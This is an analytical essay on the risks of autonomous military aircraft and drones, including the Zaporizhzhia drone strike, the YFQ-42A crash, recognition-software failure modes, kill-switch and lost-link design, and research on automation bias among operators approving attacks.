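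Accounts of the strike differ on how much people decided. In the International Business Times version, operators sent the drone only to the "general vicinity" of the station. A summary in an OECD incident database, *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), says the software selected the station, but the database labels that summary as AI-generated. Both versions seem to retell Kramer's report loosely, without new evidence. The best account is therefore that people chose the station and software chose an object there.

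On its approach to that object, the drone failed to get past a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

The immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been bad flying, and there is no sign that the software mistook anyone for a target. A drone on a fixed course could have hit the same wall, while a pilot with a video link might have steered around it. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. If so, people had already put civilians in danger by sending an armed drone to a petrol station in a city.

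The evidence that software was choosing targets comes from the drones' equipment, radio silence and code. The drones carried cameras but no antennas. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos*, a longer Spanish version of Kramer's report. Investigators recovered Jetson Orin computers, which Nvidia confirmed from photographs were genuine. The Ukrainians say they could read the computers' contents because nobody had encrypted them. They found pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack, including propane tanks.

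A missing antenna is weak evidence on its own that a drone chooses its targets, because a drone can follow a preprogrammed route without one. El País adds that such a drone wouldn't need an Nvidia chip. A simple autopilot wouldn't, but a drone that navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures could use the chip for navigation alone. The list of target types is much better evidence, but only the Ukrainian side has examined it.

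There is also some doubt about which wreckage the evidence came from. Reporters saw the remains of two other drones, which had failed to explode, and the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes. Kramer's sources say they read the chip from the attack, but The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says the computers were found in the wreckage of other drones. The case that Russia is testing drones that pick their own targets is strong. There is also a good case that this drone was doing so on 6 July, but it rests on the word of Ukrainian officials.

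Even if every detail is right, the Molniya might not be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions. An operator who selects one station and the tanks in it has arguably selected a "specific target group", which would make the drone semi-autonomous. That reasoning would not apply if the drone could search elsewhere after finding no tanks at the station, but nobody has said whether it could.

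Zaporizhzhia's defenders have since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. This may save the tanks, but a drone that can't recognise them may instead attack something else that looks like a propane tank.

### From these weapons to a combat aircraft

A CCA should have much better sensors than a Molniya, and it can receive data from other aircraft. That ought to reduce errors like the one that killed the Tornado's crew, but it may help less with false tracks like the one that led to the loss of the F/A-18. When aircraft share their tracks, a false one can spread to all of them, and several displays showing the same track look like confirmation even if they all depend on the same radar.

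A CCA has one advantage over a Patriot battery when it is defending only itself. It can wait before shooting, because losing it would cost money but no lives. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado believed that a missile was about to hit them, and if they had waited briefly, they would probably have learned that it was not a missile. When a CCA is protecting a crewed fighter, however, waiting puts the pilot at risk, so there is again pressure to shoot early. Protecting crewed fighters is a large part of why the Air Force is buying CCAs.

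Longer flights give the software more chances to make mistakes. Zaporizhzhia is less than 15 kilometres from the front, so a Molniya may need to operate for only a few minutes. CCAs can patrol for much longer and meet far more traffic. Suppose 150 of them each meet ten harmless aircraft a day, and the software wrongly labels one in 20,000 as hostile. This error rate is only illustrative, because its order of magnitude is based on the Patriot record, which covers flights rather than encounters. The fleet would produce a false hostile label about every 13 days, and a person would have to catch each one.

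The harm from a mistaken strike depends on what the weapon hits, not just on its power. An AIM-120 fired at the wrong target does more harm if it hits a full airliner than if it hits a drone. The risk to airliners can't be estimated from a strike on a petrol station or from the case of a Patriot battery that was defending a fixed place.

Nobody can yet calculate an error rate for autonomous drones from the war in Ukraine either. McAuliffe says there are no reliable figures for how many drones with AI functions each side has used, but that they seem to be a small percentage of the millions deployed. The known errors aren't a representative sample. The Patriot shootdowns led to inquiries because the victims were allies, and investigators studied the Zaporizhzhia drones because they fell in a city that Ukraine controls. If an autonomous drone kills the wrong person behind enemy lines, the side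 that launched it may never find out.

Weapons without a data link may leave no video or operator logs behind, according to Small Wars Journal, but a CCA is meant to land again and can bring its recordings back. The Air Force could then count the harmless aircraft that the software labelled hostile, including those a pilot decided not to shoot at, and could start in peacetime.

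## How the software of a combat aircraft can fail

Nobody has reported a CCA attacking the wrong target, but a mistake in ordinary flight software has already destroyed one. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed just after taking off from a General Atomics airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, according to General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026). Software can also fail when all of its code works as the engineers intended.

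### A wrong figure in the autopilot

In *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), General Atomics blamed the crash of a YFQ-42A drone on an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft" and called the aircraft a total loss. The company reviewed the crash with the Air Force, changed the software, and resumed flights on 20 May, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026).

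The autopilot needs those two figures because it uses a model of the aircraft to calculate how far to move the control surfaces to produce a given motion, such as a climb. If the aircraft is 20 per cent too heavy in the model, the autopilot will command roughly 20 per cent too much force. A wrong centre of gravity can be worse, because an aircraft that balances further back than it does in the model reacts more sharply to its controls and may not steady itself afterwards. General Atomics' statement doesn't explain how the miscalculation arose.

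General Atomics' president, David Alexander, told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the company's standard autopilot has flown almost 700,000 sorties, but on drones that don't manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed a new one that could handle a fighter's sharp turns without overstressing the aircraft, and by June that autopilot had made only about 43 flights. Alexander said the company was moving quickly, as the customer had asked.

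This was an ordinary engineering fault. The autopilot is separate from the mission software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026), so it does not recognise targets or choose tactics. Crewed fighters also rely on flight computers, and a wrong balance figure could crash one too. The crash is therefore weak evidence about whether a CCA would shoot at an airliner, though it shows how new some of the software is.

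Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the episode supported the policy of taking risks in testing to avoid them in operations. The policy is reasonable for an aircraft with nobody aboard, but it only helps with faults that testing reveals.

Some faults appear only in situations that nobody thought to test. According to Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the onboard computers of eight F-22 fighters failed as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The engineers knew about the date line but hadn't found out what their software would do there. The pilots got home by following their tanker aircraft.

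Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower rate would leave about 2,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless.

### Conditions missing from the training data

Target recognition is harder to check because nobody writes down the rule it follows. Engineers give the program thousands of labelled examples and adjust it until its answers match the labels. This works only if what the aircraft later meets resembles the examples. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) describes sets of simulated aerial images in different kinds of weather, built to study what happens when it doesn't. Two of the researchers came from the US Defense Department and West Point, so the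 military is aware of the problem.

Engineers call the mismatch distribution shift, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes several forms of it. The distribution of sensor inputs changes when a program trained on daytime pictures has to work at night. The distribution of correct labels changes when some kinds of aircraft become more common or a new kind appears. A program trained to recognize 20 types of aircraft will usually label a new type as one of those 20.

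The correct label for the same input, *p(y|x)*, can change as well. Russia and Ukraine both fly the MiG-29, so even a program that recognised the type perfectly could fail to identify whose aircraft it was, and a label that was correct in one war could be wrong in the next.

A change in the proportion of hostile aircraft is easy to overlook because each aircraft still looks familiar. Suppose half the aircraft in the training simulator are hostile, and the program learns to report its confidence accurately there. It then patrols an area where one aircraft in 1,000 is hostile, and it labels a track "hostile, 90 per cent". In the simulator, the evidence behind that label multiplied even odds by nine. On patrol, the odds start at 1 to 999, so the same evidence raises them only to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9 per cent. The operator still sees "90 per cent". Engineers can correct for this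 if they know the real proportion, but in a crisis it may change from day to day.

The program's confidence may also be no guide to its accuracy. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition programs identified static and wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Programs have improved a great deal since then, but *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) cites recent tests in which even large models built for a particular field performed unevenly when conditions changed.

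That paper proposes monitoring the program in use to detect when its inputs start to differ from the training data. Such a monitor would be worth having on a CCA. It can warn the operator that a label may be wrong, but it can't supply the right one. And because much of what happens in a war is unusual, the warnings might be so frequent that operators soon learn to ignore them.

Most of this research uses pictures, whereas a CCA firing beyond visual range depends mainly on radar. The same reasoning applies to any software that learns from examples, but nobody outside the CCA programme can say how large the effect would be. People have the same problem. The F-15 pilots who shot down two Black Hawks in 1994, for example, had seen few pictures of helicopters with external fuel tanks.

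### An enemy who wants the software to fail

An enemy, unlike bad weather, deliberately looks for a program's weak points. Someone with a copy of a recognition program can calculate which small changes to the pattern on an object would most lower the program's detection score, make them, and repeat until the program no longer detects the object. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing patterns designed to hide people from drones, which substantially reduced detection by several of the eight programs tested. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a way to alter a vehicle's whole appearance that is meant to fool software while looking normal to a person.

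An enemy wouldn't normally have a CCA's software to practise on, but it might recover the software from an aircraft that crashes in its territory. Ukrainian investigators say they could read the code in Russian attack drones because it was unencrypted.

Deception in air combat mostly involves radar signals. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. If a jammer records the radar's pulse and sends back a copy ten microseconds late, the radar shows an aircraft 1.5 kilometres further away than the real one, because radio waves travel three kilometres in that time and the radar assumes a round trip. The same trick can be used against crewed fighters and their missiles.

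Enemies can also exploit how an aircraft behaves, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking. If CCAs always chase the nearest intruder, a cheap drone can lead them away from the fighter they are supposed to protect. Making the aircraft less predictable is the obvious defence, but their own operators and testers need to know what they will do. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, points to the same conflict, noting that a commander doesn't want friendly weapons to be so predictable that the enemy can counter them.

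Deception usually causes a missed target or a wasted missile, neither of which is a wrongful engagement. It endangers bystanders when a false track or a decoy draws a missile towards airspace where civilians are flying. An enemy fighter hiding near an airliner's route could cause this without intending to harm the airliner.

### One false track on many screens

Shared tracks can make one radar's evidence look like confirmation from several aircraft, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate.

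Suppose aircraft A's software starts by giving a track a 50 per cent chance of being hostile, and radar data then raise this to 70 per cent. A sends the estimate to aircraft B, which has no sensor data of its own on the track. B sends it back, and A's software counts it as a second, independent report. Multiplying odds of 7 to 3 by 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9, so A's estimate rises to 84 per cent. If aircraft C repeats the report too, the estimate rises to 93 per cent, although no sensor has collected anything new.

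Engineers mark each report with its origin so that the software counts each observation only once. This protection fails if the markings get lost or mixed up.

A similar problem, a mix-up of track numbers, may have misled the crew of the USS Vincennes. According to one reconstruction, recounted in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), the mix-up began when the ship's system automatically replaced the airliner's number with one that the nearby USS Sides had entered. The system did not alert the crew to the change.

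The usual remedy for a doubtful sensor is a second sensor. If two sensors each mislabel one track in 100 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one track in 10,000. If both run the same software and receive the same false signal, both could be wrong about close to one track in 100. UNIDIR warns that backups can also cause accidents, because extra parts interact in ways that operators can't see and people take more risks when they think something else will catch a mistake. A second sensor can still help, but it should be of a different type and observe from a different place.

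### Programs that meet for the first time

Engineers can test their own aircraft together, but they can't test them against the enemy's current software because they don't have access to it.

The standard warning about automated systems is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. According to the first official report, an automated program took 20 minutes to complete a sale that would normally have taken several hours, and high-speed trading programs then reacted to the sale and to each other. Researchers have disputed that account, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with market manipulation. Scharre's conclusion that automated trading at least made the crash worse seems safe.

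Two air forces could create a similar loop out of rules that look harmless separately. For example, one side's aircraft might turn towards anything that aims a targeting radar at them, while the other side's aircraft aim a targeting radar at anything that turns towards them. A single stray turn would set off both rules. Two jets flying at each other at 280 metres per second each would cover a gap of 40 kilometres in about 71 seconds, leaving their operators little time to work out what started it. In Iraq in 2003, an American F-16 got into a brief fight of this kind with a Patriot battery on its own side.

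Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when a price falls too fast, and on one day in August 2015 they did so more than 1,000 times. Scharre points out that nobody can pause a war in this way. Each air force would have to build similar automatic limits into its own aircraft without knowing whether the enemy had done the same.

Unlike a trading program, which can place thousands of orders a second, a CCA carries a few missiles and, under present policy, can't fire one until a person orders the attack. For now, an alarming encounter is a more likely result than a battle.

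### The same fault in 200 aircraft

Any of these failures becomes more serious if it affects many aircraft at once. Suppose, for illustration, that an air force sends up 200 aircraft, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious software failure during the operation. The expected number of failures is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, whether the aircraft fail independently or one shared fault makes them all fail together.

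| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one aircraft fails | about 18% | 0.1% |
| Chance that two or more fail | about 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 200 fail | practically zero | 0.1% |

The fleet with the shared fault will have no failures in 999 operations out of 1,000, but in the remaining one every aircraft will fail. An air force can replace one aircraft in 200 quite easily, but it might lose a war if all 200 stopped working or attacked the wrong targets.

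Real fleets fall somewhere in between. If a tenth of each aircraft's risk came from shared faults and the rest from faults of its own, the average number of aircraft lost would still be 0.2, and the chance of losing all 200 would be 1 in 10,000.

A fault shared by every aircraft in a fleet doesn't always affect them all at the same time. The other YFQ-42As presumably had the same autopilot in April, yet only one crashed. The F-22s failed together because they all crossed the date line at the same time. A faulty software update, a new jamming signal or an unfamiliar enemy aircraft could also affect a whole fleet in one day.

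A pilot's mistake usually affects only one aircraft. A trainee recently crashed an OA-1K, a crewed American attack aircraft, by accidentally shutting off its fuel (Aviation Week, *Investigation Finds Trainer Pilot Error Caused First OA-1K Crash*, 2026). If the valve is easy to hit by accident, every OA-1K has the same weakness, but each further crash would still require another pilot to make the same mistake. Scharre argues that people differ so much that thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same error.

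He is mostly right, though one false report can mislead many people, as may have happened with the F-15s over Kuwait. When engineers correct a program, they correct every copy, whereas each new pilot has to learn the lesson again.

Variety among the aircraft gives some protection. While the YFQ-42A was grounded, airmen kept flying Anduril's YFQ-44A. If two suppliers each provided the mission software for half the fleet, a fault in one supplier's program would affect no more than 100 of the 200 aircraft, unless both suppliers had made the same mistake. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier, which should make the software easier to maintain but would reduce this protection.

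### Scharre's case that some accidents are unavoidable

Scharre's argument starts from normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow held that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so parts that seem unrelated can affect each other, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

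At Three Mile Island, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed and the water couldn't get through. A repair tag hid the valve's indicator light. Then a relief valve stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All of this happened in 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Engineers could have prevented any one of these faults, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

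Scharre thinks autonomous weapons will have both properties and will also face an enemy trying to make them fail. Better design and testing would make accidents rarer, but over a long enough period some will happen. He therefore considers how much damage a weapon could do before a person regains control, which he calls its damage potential. This depends on how destructive the weapon is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can go, and how long people take to notice and correct the problem. When many weapons share the same software, he adds up the damage potential of all those in use at the time.

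He compares four weapons that attack radars, two of them hypothetical, and supposes that each uses the same faulty recognition software:

| Weapon | Time in the air | Wrong targets it could hit before people stop it |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | about 4.5 minutes | one |
| Harpy, a drone that destroys itself in its attack | more than 2.5 hours | one for each Harpy already launched |
| Reusable drone, a person approves each target (hypothetical) | perhaps 8 to 24 hours | probably one, after which the person can refuse |
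| Reusable drone that picks its own targets (hypothetical) | perhaps 8 to 24 hours | as many as it has missiles |

The person in the third row probably won't prevent the first error. Operators approved or triggered both fatal Patriot errors in Iraq. But people could then stop the batteries from firing again, and Scharre considers this ability the main safety benefit of human approval. If 200 CCAs carried two missiles each and chose their own targets, a shared fault could in principle cause 400 wrongful engagements. If a person ordered each attack, the same fault would probably cause a handful, as long as the operators heard about the first errors in time.

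The claim that accidents will happen "over a long enough time" gives no rate. It is consistent with one accident a month or one a century, so a government can't use it to judge whether an aircraft is safe enough to buy. Damage potential is more useful because people can estimate it without knowing how likely a failure is. Scharre acknowledges that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one a person controls.

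He also compares autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, not with the older weapons that Luckey has in mind. A minefield also rates poorly by his measure, because nobody can recall the mines.

### Organisations that rarely have accidents

Some researchers think Perrow was too pessimistic. They study "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with fewer accidents than one would expect. People in these organisations worry constantly about small failures, let whoever knows most make the decision regardless of rank, and train all the time. If these practices prevent accidents, an air force could run CCAs safely by adopting them.

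UNIDIR doubts that the methods would carry over to autonomous weapons. A carrier's crew can see something going wrong on deck and shout. The operators of a distant aircraft may not see the problem, and a good safety culture at the base can't change what the software does in the air. Armies also have aims that compete with safety, and a commander who wants to surprise an enemy might prefer radio silence to the ability to stop a weapon that goes wrong. Ding adds that researchers often studied these organisations in non-combat work, where safety didn't have to compete with fighting.

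A CCA suits these methods better than most of the weapons UNIDIR had in mind, because it returns with its recordings and can fly thousands of practice missions in peacetime. After the April crash, General Atomics and the Air Force stopped flying, looked for the cause and fixed it, which is roughly what the theory recommends. Doing this would be harder during a war.

### Mistakes made years before the accident

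Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks both theories start too late because they focus on how armed forces use a system. Years before then, engineers and procurement officials have already made many of the decisions that matter for safety. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents that put 70 to 90 per cent of such decisions in the concept stage.

The American military has usually developed software through a "waterfall" process. Officials write down the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and its users try it near the end, when it may be too late or too expensive to change much. Ding expects this process to produce confusing controls and leave weaknesses undiscovered or unrepaired.

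The Vincennes had such a weakness in its display, which did not indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served in Vietnam on ships with similar systems, wanted such an indicator in the 1970s. He remembers screaming at his boss about it. RCA sent its requirements to the Navy, which replied in a single meeting of a few hours, and the display went into service without the indicator.

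In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery missed a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, because the battery's timing became less accurate the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would leave the computer on for so long. Someone needed to ask the crews how they used it. The failure fits neither of the other theories well, because it didn't come from a mysterious interaction between parts and better discipline in the battery wouldn't have prevented it.

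In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. Its new touch-screen controls had confused the crew about who was steering. The Navy had not consulted its own specialists on how people use equipment. When it asked ships' crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

Ding's counterexample is the software the Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with its users. When it began to fail under the load of 2,627 flights, the developers repaired it within 12 hours.

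These cases show that procurement contributed to the accidents, but not how much, since Ding says that each accident had several overlapping causes. All four cases are American, and he chose three of them because something went wrong, which leaves out waterfall software that has worked safely for years. The Kabul program planned flights and did not fire weapons, and he acknowledges that one mission is limited evidence. Still, his explanation is more useful in practice than Perrow's, because an air force can change how it buys software.

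The CCA programme already does some of what he recommends. In April, before the Air Force had ordered production aircraft, ordinary airmen rather than engineers or test pilots flew the YFQ-44A in an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base. The common technical standard should also make it easier to change the mission software after pilots complain. But a bad update, released quickly, could put the same new fault into every aircraft in the fleet, which would matter less with a scheduling program. It would make sense to try each update on a few aircraft first.

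## Human approval, lost links and the kill switch

The obvious remedy for these software failures is to have a person approve every attack, and the Air Force promises this for CCAs. How much this reduces the risk depends on which decisions that person actually makes and how likely they are to notice when the software is wrong.

### What the operator decides

The U.S. Air Force has promised that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons." This is compatible with General White's phrase "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters" if the operator chooses the track and the aircraft does the rest. Trevithick quotes Anduril's statement that the aircraft fired "as instructed" in the July test, which fits this reading.

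The word "employ" causes some of the confusion. FlightGlobal's *US Air Force confirms selection of first autonomous fighter coming by year-end* (2026) lists "air-to-air weapons employment" among the mission software's jobs, which sounds like what the Air Force says a CCA won't do by itself.

Pilots are also testing broader orders. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave high-level instructions to a single YFQ-44A, whose software determined how to carry them out, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force hasn't disclosed which simulated combat tasks the aircraft performed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how specific the orders were.

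How much the pilot actually decides depends mostly on the "parameters" of the order. An order to attack a certain track could be valid for ten seconds or for ten minutes. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds and 150 kilometres in ten minutes. Throughout that time, the software has to determine whether it is still following the aircraft the pilot meant. The order could also require the CCA to request approval again if the target turns away or another aircraft comes close. The tighter these limits are, the closer the pilot's decision is to pulling a trigger rather than approving a plan. The Air Force doesn't appear to have published any of them.

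### The kill switch

Luckey told CBS News that all of Anduril's weapons have a "kill switch" that lets a human operator intervene. The switch is for stopping an attack that has already begun, or an aircraft that is behaving strangely, whereas human approval is supposed to prevent attacks that nobody ordered.

A kill switch works only if its signal arrives. In the same interview, Luckey said Anduril's Dive XL submarine could carry out a months-long mission without anyone communicating with it. Unless the submarine periodically checks for a signal, its kill switch is useless for those months. A CCA will normally be in contact, but an operator may most want to stop it when the enemy is jamming its radio or has hacked its software.

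The operator also has to notice the problem in time. Suppose a missile averages 1,000 metres per second, and the operator needs 25 seconds to notice a problem, identify it and press the switch. If the target is 40 kilometres away at launch, the operator has 15 seconds to spare. If it is 20 kilometres away, the missile arrives five seconds before the operator presses the switch. It isn't clear whether Anduril's switch can stop only the Fury or also a missile it has already fired.

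"Kill switch" is probably the wrong term for a jet, since an aircraft of more than two tonnes would crash if it were shut down in flight. It would usually be safer to lock its weapons and send it to an empty area.

Engineers could build such a switch in two ways. The aircraft could carry on until it receives a signal to stop, but an enemy who jams the link would then also prevent its users from stopping it. Or it could keep its permission to fire only while it receives a regular signal, so that jamming disarms it. The second design seems clearly better for a CCA under the present policy. Without a link, the aircraft can't receive new orders to attack anyway, so disarming it only prevents it from carrying out the orders it already has. A weapon meant to find its own targets would lose much more military capability if jamming disarmed it. Luckey didn't say which design Anduril uses.

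### When the link goes dead

No one can guarantee a radio link in a war, although the Air Force's release says that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". In a test that General Atomics announced in May 2026, the pilot of a parked F-35 used a tablet and a beyond-line-of-sight link to direct an Avenger drone in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *GA-ASI, US Air Force demonstrate advanced crewed-uncrewed teaming* says that satellites in low orbit made the connection more resilient. That should make failures rarer, but the aircraft still needs a rule for what to do when the link fails.

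Shield AI (2026) advertises that its software, which has flown the YFQ-44A, works "in environments where the datalink goes dark", but it doesn't say whether that includes firing weapons. The claim is compatible with the Air Force's promise if a CCA that has lost contact may keep flying and searching but may not start an attack. No official rule for CCAs seems to be public, but there are four basic options.

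An aircraft that loses its link can fly home. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* mentions that many remotely controlled aircraft already have routines for this. With its weapons locked, a returning CCA is unlikely to attack anyone, but it could collide with other traffic or surprise a friendly air-defence crew, because nobody can redirect it or check what it is doing. The military drawback is that an enemy with a good jammer can send the whole escort home and leave the crewed fighter unprotected by it.

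Loitering, or circling until contact returns, makes sense if the interruption is likely to be short, because the pilot gets the aircraft back sooner. But a circling CCA is an easy target, several waiting in the same place could collide, and the aircraft needs another rule for when fuel runs low.

The enemy gains least from jamming if the aircraft continues its mission, but the risk depends on what the aircraft may do without its link. A CCA that only keeps searching with its radar adds little danger. One that completes an attack its operator has already ordered is riskier, because the operator may learn a moment later that the target is friendly and have no way to tell the aircraft. A short time limit on each order would reduce this risk. If the CCA may also pick new targets, it becomes an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, and the enemy controls when that happens by jamming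 the link.

Finally, the aircraft can destroy itself. This rules out a wrongful engagement and keeps the software out of enemy hands, but the wreckage may fall on someone. The Air Force could also lose an aircraft worth perhaps $30 million because of a faulty antenna, or because an enemy jammed the link. Self-destruction seems justified only as a last resort, for a CCA that can't get home and would otherwise come down in enemy territory.

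A combination would probably work best. For example, an aircraft that loses its link could finish an attack only if the order was no more than a few seconds old. It could then lock its weapons, fly towards a place where the link is likely to work, and go home if it still can't connect.

### How well people catch a wrong label

Even with a perfect link, human approval prevents a mistake only if the person rejects the software's recommendation when it is wrong. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies.

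*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this bias with a task quite close to a CCA operator's. It surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 per country, in nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with the features partly or fully hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from what the survey described as an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the survey described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

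People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to trust AI but not enough to know its limits. People who had done well during practice also changed their answers less often.

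The differences are small, and they measure how often people changed their minds, not how often they were wrong to do so. Someone who ignored all advice would seem to have no automation bias, but would also reject good advice.

In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) addressed that problem by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey, using the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

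| AI advice in the easier rounds | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, as a share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The overall figure of 3.9 per cent understates the cadets' tendency to make this error, because it includes trials in which the advice was right and they could not make it. The middle row is the relevant one for approving attacks.

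The alarming result in the last row probably means little. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, which should give about 524 trials with advice. The researchers analysed 516, so they seem to have included trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would then count as having rejected good advice.

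Still, the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. Kahn and colleagues think their training may be the reason, but they can't prove it. The cadets also took the survey three years later, when people had more experience of AI, and a much larger share of the cadets were men.

The middle row gives some idea of how much approval could reduce wrongful attacks. In the earlier illustration, a fleet of 150 CCAs produced a false "hostile" label about every 13 days. If operators accepted 8.3 per cent of those labels, they would order a wrongful attack about every 160 days. If they accepted half, they would order one about every 27 days. The dispute over whether approval is a real safeguard is largely about what percentage of false labels operators would accept.

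CCA operators may well do worse than the cadets, who had a picture and committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice. A pilot may see the software's label first, and beyond visual range may have nothing to check it against except the radar data that produced it. The advice in the experiment was also wrong much more often than an air force would tolerate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate. So as the software improves, operators will probably catch a smaller share of its remaining mistakes. The total number of wrongful attacks could still fall if the software made few enough mistakes.

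The experiments also didn't test whether people miss problems when the software fails to raise an alarm, because participants always had to answer first. The staff who expected Maven to flag outdated information before the Minab strike apparently made this kind of error.

### One pilot and several aircraft

A fighter pilot will have much more to do than look at one picture. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, quotes Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, who said in December that "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators. He was speaking generally, but then applied the problem to CCAs. He said the Air Force probably hasn't finished the job unless the pilot's decision is largely intuitive.

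People have proposed between three and eight CCAs for each crewed fighter, and the Air Force hasn't made clear how many it expects one person to manage. If each CCA needed a decision every two minutes, a pilot flying a fighter in combat would also have to make a decision every 40 seconds with three CCAs, or every 15 seconds with eight. Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of a pilot directing several CCAs. The October test used only one, so it provides little evidence about the workload.

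Cropsey's remedy is a simpler display, which he compared to a phone that hides its complexity from the user. A pilot under this kind of pressure needs one, but a screen that shows only "hostile" and a button makes the decision easier partly by hiding the reasons to doubt it. If the pilot is to catch errors before approving, the display has to show when the evidence is weak, for example when every report of a track comes from a single radar.

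### Safeguard or formality

Ray Ramos, whose Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009, has seen human judgment fail but still argues for human judgment over autonomous weapons in his essay *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026).

An American attack in Afghanistan shows both that human approval can fail and that human judgment can limit the harm. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a Predator crew watched a few vehicles for about three and a half hours. According to CNA, image analysts at another site told the crew that they had seen children, but the soldiers on the ground who had to decide whether to attack never learned of it. People were involved at every stage and had plenty of time, yet they approved the attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicles and caused 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped firing when they saw people running in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested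 that they were women. A weapon programmed to destroy the vehicles and everyone in them might well have continued.

People who regard human approval as a formality can point to an incident near Basra in March 2003. Two American A-10 pilots saw orange objects on a convoy and wondered whether they were the panels that allied vehicles displayed. They rightly asked their controller, who told them that no friendly forces were nearby. The pilots decided the objects were rockets and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four. Their approval added no protection because it relied on the same wrong information as the order to attack. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado was in a similar position.

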